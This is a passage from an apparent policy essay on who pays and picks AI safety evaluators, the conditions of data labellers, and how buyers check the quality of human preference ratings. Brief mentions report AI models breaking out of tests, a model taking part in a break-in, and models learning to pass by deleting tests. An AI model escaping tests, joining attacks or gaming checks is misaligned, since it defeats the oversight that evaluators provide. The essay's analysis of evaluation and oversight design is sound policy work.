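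After METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, some people assumed that it was overseeing the developers, though nobody had intended to give that impression. METR had to explain publicly that it had not audited either model. It had worked under confidentiality agreements with no right to publish what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release.

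Experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that the two companies' calls for caution and testing might increase their political influence and attract investors before they list on the stock market. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk draws attention away from systems that armies already use to kill people. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A company with a commercial motive can still be right that its models need testing, but the motive is a reason to look closely at which tests it advertises.

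The best defence against unearned credit is an evaluator that publishes unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

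METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them. It stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what the public should learn. Readers who know only that four developers took part will give them all equal credit, including the worst of them.

Buying assurance can also blur responsibility. A developer that releases a model on its own authority has to answer for the result. If an outside evaluator has reviewed the model, the developer can point to the review, the evaluator can reply that it saw only what the developer provided, and both may be telling the truth. Staff may also keep doubts to themselves because they expect the evaluator to find any problems, while the evaluator assumes staff would have mentioned anything serious.

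A written division of duties would prevent some of this. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes how Anthropic set new requirements for the outside organisations that run high-risk tests after its models broke out of tests in 2026. It is more important that the developer keep the decision to release, and the liability for it, whatever the evaluator concludes. The evaluator should then be responsible only for the quality of its own review.

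### Safety data that makes models more capable

Some sceptics also question the label "alignment data", because the same data makes models more capable. After its first stage of training, a model can often do a task but does not do it when asked. Training on preference comparisons teaches it to follow instructions, which makes it both easier to control and much more useful. Raters preferred the answers of a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion but no such training. Practice environments also have both effects, since one that teaches a model to repair software without deleting the tests also makes it better at repairing software.

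A vendor can therefore sell a product that speeds up AI development and describe it as safety work. This description may attract donors and employees who would refuse to help if they thought of the product as capability work. The developer that buys it can count the purchase as safety spending.

Defenders reply that a model that ignores instructions is also unsafe, and that developers would train their models to follow instructions whatever the data was called. They are right that usefulness alone doesn't show that the label is false. But some data is much more specific to safety than the rest, and buyers could measure the difference by testing a model's general abilities before and after training on it. Chen and colleagues ran such tests to make sure that abilities had not fallen, and the same tests could show whether abilities had risen, at least in the few areas covered. Moving the work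 in-house would not help, because data made by employees has the same effect on the model.

### The people who label harmful text

A filter that recognises descriptions of abuse has to learn from examples, and for most of the industry's history a person has had to read and label them. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had bought this work from Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. The texts described murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 of that. Workers told Time they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four of those interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

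Sama disputed these figures. It said the expected number was 70 passages, workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. It ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. OpenAI said Sama had been responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI had thus left the workers' welfare to a supplier that had to pay for it out of a fixed hourly rate.

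Similar complaints have since come from workers in the United States. In January 2025 contractors sued Scale AI in California, alleging that they had suffered psychological harm from writing and reviewing material about violence and abuse without proper protection. Scale replied that it warned people about sensitive content, let them opt out and offered wellness programmes. In May a worker sued Surge AI, alleging that it underpaid its raters by misclassifying them as independent contractors. Both companies have contested such claims. In September the Guardian interviewed raters who checked answers from Google's models for the contractor GlobalLogic, where pay started at $16 an hour. Some said they had encountered violent or sexual material in their work without warning.

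The conditions that the Kenyan workers described would have been cheap to improve. By Time's figures, raising take-home pay from $2 to $4 an hour would have added about 16% to OpenAI's bill, before tax. Defenders of outsourcing point out that the jobs can pay better than the local alternatives, and that without the labels many more people would come across the material in a chatbot's answers, but neither point justifies those conditions. A developer can write minimum pay, shorter shifts and counselling into the contract. It can also hire the labellers itself, which makes it harder to blame a supplier, but somebody still has to read the same texts. Having a model do the labelling spares people most of that reading, though someone has to check the cases the model gets wrong.

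## The case for evaluators whom the developer neither pays nor picks

Some people who want outsiders to test models and check companies' claims think a developer should neither choose its evaluator nor control the evaluator's income. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

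Money can affect even an honest evaluator's work. Evaluation involves many judgement calls, such as whether to spend another week on a worrying result that may be a fluke. An evaluator that gets half its income from one developer will find it easier to drop such a result.

Who chooses the evaluator would matter even if payment had no effect on the findings. Imagine ten honest evaluators who differ in how much evidence they want before they call a model safe. Developers who can choose among them will tend to hire the least demanding. Each report will state what its writer believes, but the public will hear mostly from the evaluators who require the least evidence.

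### Three powers over an evaluator

A developer can have power over an evaluator by paying it, picking it or being able to dismiss it. Dismissal includes declining to renew a contract and cutting off access to models or staff. These powers don't always go together. American drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, but they cannot choose or dismiss their reviewers. Anthropic, by contrast, pays METR nothing but could end its access.

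An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the developer financially. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that Senator Jerry McNerney's office reposted. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

### A pooled industry fund

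Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. After that, each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Donors could also contribute to the fund.

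An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool resources. The nonprofit would approve a set of evaluation methods and qualify assessors based on their red-teaming experience and internal security. It would move assessors to a different company after a fixed period so that they didn't grow too close to one client. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and a company that retaliated would face sanctions.

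The obvious weakness is that the money still comes from developers, who could stop contributing. A fund that expects $50 million from a company next year has some reason to avoid evaluators whom that company dislikes. But this pressure is much weaker than in an ordinary contract. A company that supplies a fifth of the fund cannot threaten an evaluator's whole income, and it would have to complain to administrators who also answer to its rivals. A legal duty to contribute would weaken the pressure further. Some evidence for the design comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported more truthfully after researchers assigned them to factories at random and paid them from a central pool.

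Capital spending seems a poor basis for the levy, though. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may have little capital spending, so it would pay less than a rival that builds data centres, even if its models were just as dangerous. A levy based on the computing used for training would fix this.

Other conflicts of interest would remain even with a fund. Many skilled evaluators come from AI companies and may hold shares that they can't sell for years. Others hope to work at an AI company later. Koivula and Tlaie accept that a fund would need professional rules alongside it.

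### State evaluators

A government can pay evaluators from taxes, hire them as civil servants and decide which models they test. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States come closest to this, and developers neither pay nor select their staff. However, both began by testing models under voluntary agreements, which let a developer end the work by refusing to share its next model. A state evaluator gets the full benefit of its independence only when the law requires developers to cooperate.

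Critics worry that a state evaluator replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. In February 2025 the British government changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed and reorganised its own institute, with more emphasis on innovation and national security. Ministers may also dislike bad news about their country's AI companies because they want those companies to win. Defenders reply that a legislature can protect an evaluator with a fixed budget and a director whom ministers can't easily remove, as many countries do with their central banks. It is also harder for one government to suppress a result if several test the same model.

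The shortage of specialists is harder to fix by law, but a state that can't hire enough evaluators can still choose and pay private ones. That would take all three powers from the developer without the government having to employ hundreds of machine learning researchers.

### Competing private regulators

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a mixture of public and private regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each AI company must buy the services of one of them. The regulator works out the detailed technical requirements and applies them to its clients. If it can't show that its approach achieves the government's outcomes, it loses its licence. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), gives as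 one example a minimum level of consumer access to credit that private regulators of banks would have to achieve.

Companies could choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield answer that the licence prevents this, because every regulator has to achieve the same outcomes and can compete only on things like price and convenience. Their answer depends on how the government rewards and punishes regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) models these incentives mathematically, assuming that companies and regulators copy the most successful strategies. It warns against bounties that reward regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, and recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have caught.

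A simplified example shows why a bounty for each client caught can reward lax regulators more than careful ones. Suppose a careful regulator's clients all behave well because they expect it to catch them if they cheat, while a lax regulator's clients all cheat and it catches three in ten. With a bounty of $100,000 per client caught, the careful regulator earns nothing and the lax one averages $30,000 per client. If the government instead pays $100,000 per client unless it discovers a violation that the regulator missed, the careful regulator earns $100,000 per client. The lax one still averages $30,000, assuming the government discovers every miss.

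The assumption that misses will be discovered is a big one for frontier AI. A government can compare regulators within a year or two by counting road accidents, but it can't do this with disasters that are rare and very large. If lax regulation caused a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance that ten years passed without one, and the lax regulator would keep its licence. The government would have to judge regulators on indirect evidence, such as whether they find faults planted in a model. This seems workable for some dangers, but it requires the government to have much of the expertise that the design was supposed to get from the market.

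### Insurers

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate evaluations, because they pay when things go wrong. Koivula and Tlaie begin with a German example from 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

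If a developer were liable for the harm its models caused, it would want insurance, and an insurer could require an evaluation before selling a policy or offer a large discount to developers that passed one. The insurer could pick the evaluator itself or accept only those it trusted. The developer might still pay for the evaluation, but it would get no discount for hiring an evaluator the insurer considered useless.

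Unlike a boiler explosion, however, a failure in a widely used model could do damage all over the world at once. Koivula and Tlaie recognise this problem and reply that strong liability laws are needed to align incentives. But liability law alone can't make a company or its insurer pay more than it has. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $100 billion catastrophe as in a $1 billion accident, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Insurance therefore looks more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as AI agents leaking customer records, than for the disasters that worry people most.

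### An inspector of auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron's collapse, let companies keep hiring their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee those auditors. Accounting firms must register with the board before they audit companies listed in the United States. The board sets standards, inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing those companies. Its money comes mainly from mandatory fees on listed companies. The act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors.

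In an AI version, a developer would still hire its auditor, but an inspector would later check some of the auditor's files to see whether the evidence supported the conclusion. An auditor that was too lenient with its clients would risk losing its right to work for any developer.

People who don't want developers to choose their evaluators object that a financial auditor still has to please its client every year and meets the inspector only occasionally. The board's own figures partly support them. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, its inspectors found that the accounting firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the share across all audits was probably lower, and most of these failures did not mean that the accounts were wrong. Defenders of this system can also say that without the board, nobody would have known about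 the failures. AI auditing has no equivalent board, so nobody can calculate how often AI evaluators reach conclusions without enough evidence.

The designs differ a good deal in how much power they leave with the developer:

| Design | Who pays the evaluator | Who picks it | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Unpaid access | Donors | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Developer, by closing off access |
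| Pooled fund | The fund, with developers' money | The fund | The fund |
| State evaluator | Taxpayers | Government | Government, and the developer if testing is voluntary |
| Licensed private regulators | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, by switching; government, by removing the licence |
| Insurer's evaluator | Insurer or developer | Insurer | Insurer, and the developer by changing insurer |
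| Inspected auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer; the inspector, by barring it |

Only a pooled fund or a state evaluator fully takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The developer still pays private regulators and inspected auditors, and the government tries to make them fear losing their licence more than losing a client.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic accepts much of the argument against developers paying their own evaluators, but for now it still pays its own. On 18 September 2026, it named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Faculty, the AI business Accenture bought in March, leads the project. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

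In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It had proposed pooled or government funding in its Advanced AI Framework in June. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements until a settled system exists. It pays Accenture directly and was discussing pilots in which METR and others would use their own money.

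The $1 billion is less likely to buy Accenture's loyalty than its size suggests, because losing the evaluation work would hardly hurt such a large company. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) puts the sum at about $200 million a year from each side and reports that Accenture had revenue of $18.72 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, $200 million is less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue.

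Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious conflict, similar to the one Andersen had at Enron. The two companies set up a joint business group and, in December 2025, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore damage a product that Accenture recommends to its clients.

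Hiring another big professional firm wouldn't necessarily help. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, expanded its own alliance with Anthropic in May 2026 (Anthropic, *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology*, 2026). Nearly all firms that advise large companies on technology want to sell AI, so a rule against commercial ties would exclude many of the organisations with enough staff for the job.

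Using several evaluators with different funders is a reasonable stopgap. If Accenture and METR examined the same question and only METR found a problem, readers could ask why. But the comparison works only if the question is the same, and Anthropic decides whether to admit each evaluator. Under this arrangement, Anthropic shares the power of payment with other funders but keeps the other two powers.

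### How far the law has gone

Illinois has gone furthest. In July 2026 its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028 they must hire an independent third party every year to audit them.

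The developer picks and pays the auditor. The act forbids either from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Its report has to list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest, describe the methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

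These rules are useful, but they don't address the pressure on auditors to keep a client. A developer that can't pay extra for a favourable report can still hire a different auditor the year after an unfavourable one. The ban on financial interests also may not cover ordinary commercial ties. The act's list of definitions does not include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like Accenture's would disqualify an auditor.

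The audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements, which include writing its own safety framework and following it. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, but a developer with undemanding safety rules could follow them perfectly and get a clean report.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer might still fear the publicity more than the fine.

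California considered something close to regulatory markets but enacted much less. Fathom, the nonprofit that wants governments to license evaluators, sponsored SB 813. An early version would have helped certified developers defend themselves against lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* describes a version from January 2026 that would have created a state commission for AI safety. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither provision. The governor signed it on 9 September. Under the law, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as proof that the developer behaved properly.

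The final law requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", and procedures for suspending them, by January 2028. A conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity would be grounds for considering suspension. The company being assessed may pay the evaluator market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. The law gives evaluators a credential but doesn't require developers to hire them.

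A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the audited company while working on the audit. It must also refuse the work if it has a business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This wording would cover commercial partnerships more easily than Illinois's does, but the law may not cover an embedded evaluation that doesn't check compliance with state law.

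The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing, the Chamber's representative argued that there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor, so a register would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. A supporter replied that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts and that AI needed something similar. The Chamber was right about the missing standards, but the state at least has time to develop them, because the register opens only in 2029 and SB 813 requires the state to publish criteria for judging auditors a year earlier.

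| Rule | Who must be audited | Who picks the auditor | Who checks the auditor | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above $500 million in revenue with a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Developer | No dedicated body | 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; voluntary | Developer | State agency, for auditors that seek its approval | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody new | State does not assign auditors | State agency, through a register | January 2029 |
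| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Act takes effect January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Developer | No licensing body; the EU's AI Office supervises the developer | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| White House accord | Nobody by law; six companies signed | No legal rule | No legal rule | Signed September 2026 |

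New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Supporters wanted an audit requirement there too, but it was dropped from both that law and California's earlier frontier AI law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The European code, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for outside model evaluations but not a full company audit. A signatory can skip these evaluations if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Because evaluators are scarce, the second exception could matter a great deal. Companies promised outside assessment in the White House accord, but one that dropped its assessor would not be breaking a law.

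Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with the annual audit that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for very large online platforms. Platforms also pick and pay their auditors under the EU law, but its rules are stricter. A firm cannot audit a platform if, in the previous year, it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. An AI law could adopt either rule without creating a new institution.

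A federal law might eventually replace parts of the Illinois system. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer will be able to meet the state's requirements by following designated federal rules that are at least as strict, including on third-party audits.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has already tried requiring audits of algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use software to score or screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the previous year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software.

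For the main calculation, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group the software selects most often. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software. The law also lets the employer or the software's seller choose and pay the auditor, and nobody licenses the auditors.

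For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as an applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such software, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, and an outsider who finds no documents can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

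The city did little to detect non-compliance. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors had found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. *Auditing Work* (2024), an study by Lara Groves and colleagues based on interviews with people in the auditing business, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because it did not clearly define an independent auditor.

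Illinois should avoid the worst of this. Its audit requirement depends on revenue and computing power, so companies have less room to decide that they are exempt. It will also apply to so few developers that journalists could quickly check all their websites. But Illinois has no body responsible for inspecting the audits, so superficial audits will be much harder to notice than missing ones.

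## Can a buyer tell good alignment data from bad?

A developer can check fairly easily whether the people who produced a batch of data were paying attention, but it is much harder to find out whether they all shared a bad habit or whether one of them planted something harmful. A buyer who can't tell good data from bad will be reluctant to pay extra for good data, so vendors will have little reason to supply it.

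### Lemons, and the trouble with inspecting information

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how a market can collapse when buyers can't tell good products from bad. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average. In the paper's main example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. If the price falls to 0.6, the owners of the best remaining cars stop selling, and the average quality falls to 0.3, worth 0.45 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

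Data vendors face a similar problem, because screening raters and giving them time to read costs money that a careless vendor saves. The common remedies Akerlof listed include guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, licences, which certify skill, and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by not coming back. Reputation should matter a great deal to data vendors, because they depend on a few very large customers, but customers can only retaliate if they notice the fault. The owner of a bad car finds out when it breaks down, but a developer that trains on poor comparisons gets a model that flatters its users slightly too much, and may never trace the flattery to the vendor.

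Inspecting the data before paying is a problem because, as Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Legal rights over how buyers use the information would help, but Arrow thought they could never be complete, because using information tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Without such rights, he suggested, a buyer might go by the average value of similar information in the past. Buyers in Akerlof's market also go by the average, which keeps down the price of good cars.

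Arrow's paradox affects some purchases more than others. A developer that orders comparisons of its own model's answers can read a few hundred before accepting the rest, and that is too few to be of much use for training. The seller of a ready-made RL environment risks more by showing it, because much of the value may lie in the idea for the task, and a competent engineer who has seen it can build a copy. Samples also mislead if the vendor chooses them. A careful buyer will draw a random sample from the finished batch, but then the vendor has to do all the work before it knows whether the buyer will accept it.

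### Hidden test questions

The simplest check on raters is to mix questions with known answers into their ordinary work. Suppose a buyer hides 20 of these, each with two possible answers, and requires a rater to get 18 right. Someone who guesses will pass 0.02% of the time. A rater who is right 80% of the time will pass 21% of the time, and one who is right 95% of the time will pass 92% of the time. The test excludes almost every guesser but also rejects about one good rater in thirteen. Lowering the pass mark to 16 would keep nearly all the good raters, but it would admit 63% of those who are right only 80% of the time.

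Questions used to screen raters need undisputed answers, which usually makes them easy. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, researchers gave a qualifying test to 50 people on Prolific, all with degrees and excellent records on the platform. Applicants saw ten pairs of answers in which one was plainly better, and had to get at least nine right. The 16 people hired had shown only that they could handle easy questions. On the real work, where the better answer was less obvious, their agreement ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the type of task.

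People may also work harder when they know they are being tested. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, worry that students who mark each other's work in online courses may take great care over the screening assignments and much less over later ones. Hiding the test questions among the real ones helps. If a rater who could be right 95% of the time guesses at half the questions, their accuracy falls to 72.5%, and they will pass the 20-question test only about 6% of the time. But if they can recognise the test questions, they can guess at everything else and still pass 92% of the time.

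The questions with known answers must therefore look like the rest, and the buyer has to replace them before raters learn to spot them. A buyer that hides 20 such questions in every batch of 200 spends a tenth of its rating budget on answers it already has, and must also pay experts to write them. Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that checking enough answers to keep everyone motivated would be very wasteful on a large job.

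### Agreement between raters

A buyer can also give several raters the same question and count how often they agree, which works even if nobody knows the answer. Raw agreement looks better than it is, though, because two people tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

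A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters agree on 73% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If two raters each mark 90% of passages as harmless without reading them, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A vendor could truthfully advertise 82% agreement, but the kappa for those ratings would be zero.

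A kappa of 0.46 may be better than it sounds. If every question has a right answer and raters make their mistakes independently, two raters who are each right 84% of the time will agree about 73% of the time, and the majority view of three such raters will be right about 93% of the time. In practice the gain can be smaller, partly because the people checking the raters also disagree with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers found that using the majority view of three raters increased the raters' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but required three times as many ratings.

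Developers published a few early measurements of agreement. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI bought ratings from Scale AI. They gave the vendor written instructions and about 100 worked examples, and asked raters to choose the best of four texts. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported agreement among the raters who produced its training data and among a separate group who did not. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers compared their own choices with those of crowd workers. The last column below gives kappa, calculated from these figures by assuming that guessers would pick each option equally often.

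| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers with each other, 2019 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI researchers with Scale's raters, judging summaries, 2019 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI researchers with Scale's raters, judging sentiment, 2019 | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| InstructGPT's training raters with each other, 2022 | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
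| InstructGPT's separate raters with each other, 2022 | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic researchers with crowd workers, 2022 | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

OpenAI's researchers knew exactly what they wanted in 2019 and still agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so much of the disagreement must come from questions with no clear best answer. They agreed even less often with Scale's raters, and the additional disagreement suggests that the raters had misunderstood the task or hadn't taken much care over it.

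The 2022 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic can't be fairly compared, because the tasks differed and raters may agree with each other more than they agree with researchers. The companies also chose their raters differently. OpenAI gave applicants a screening test. Anthropic's team guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so it checked their writing and did not filter them by the quality of their ratings. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. The team found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, but workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced data much faster.

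High agreement among raters doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share a bad habit. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise articles using 60,000 human judgements, and it learned to copy whole sentences. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters apparently treated copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Raters even preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries written by people. Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, though they could have checked by clicking.

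### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction is a family of rules for paying raters when the buyer doesn't know the right answers. The basic idea is to pay raters when their answers match, but a crude version would encourage everyone to give the same answer every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule removes that incentive by subtracting the agreement expected from how often each rater gives each answer.

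Suppose two raters are marking passages as harmful or harmless. For a passage they both see, each earns

R = A − B, where B = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

A is 1 if the two raters give the same answer on the shared passage and 0 if they don't. The buyer calculates x as the share of other passages that the first rater marked harmful, and y as the same share for the second rater, using a different set of passages. If each rater marked one of four other passages harmful, x and y are both 0.25, and B is 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625. The raters score 0.375 if they agree on the shared passage and −0.625 if they disagree. If both always answer "harmless", A and B are both 1, so they earn nothing.

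Careful raters earn more than guessers in the long run. If half the passages are harmful and both raters are right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of them. Subtracting B, which averages 0.5, gives each rater an average score of 0.18 per passage. Anyone who guesses averages zero, however careful their partner is. The buyer pays enough per point to make the effort worthwhile, and can add a fixed amount so that nobody's payment is negative.

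Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, under their assumptions, no rater can gain by slacking or lying while the others work hard and answer honestly. They also proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays the raters more. Their assumptions include that raters don't know who their partners are, so they can't collude, and that a rater who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss.

Real raters can break the second assumption without colluding. If raters asked to choose the better of two answers all pick the longer one, they need only a glance and agree every time. If the longer answer appears first about half the time, B is 0.5 and everyone scores 0.5, nearly three times the careful readers' score. The rule penalises ratings that ignore the question, but it can't detect ratings based on the wrong feature of it.

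Secretly pairing raters with trusted experts would help, but it could require many experts. Suppose the longer answer is better 60% of the time, a careful rater is right 80% of the time and an expert is right 95% of the time. If all the other raters pick the longer answer, a rater will earn more by reading carefully only if the buyer pairs them with an expert for at least about 70% of questions, and a buyer with that many expert ratings might as well use those instead.

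Raters can also use AI chatbots as a shortcut. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that the share might be lower for tasks that suit language models less well. Models have improved greatly since then, and a rater who only chooses between two answers leaves less evidence of using one than a worker who writes a summary.

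Raters who all consult the same chatbot could pass the hidden tests, agree with each other and collect the bonuses for agreement. The developer would then be paying human wages for the chatbot's answers. It might also be training its model to repeat the chatbot's mistakes, which it may have hired people to catch.

But the chatbot's opinion may be better than the rater's. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 answers, with about five people judging each one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the human average. The researchers examined cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. They suggested that the workers might have lacked knowledge or time.

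They were also defending their own decision to use AI judges, so their view of the disagreements is weaker evidence than the agreement scores. We also can't learn much from these figures about the doctors, lawyers and programmers whose judgements vendors now sell at much higher prices. Experts should do better on questions within their field, but they can be careless too, and they have more money to gain from using a chatbot to work faster.

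### Trying the data on a small model

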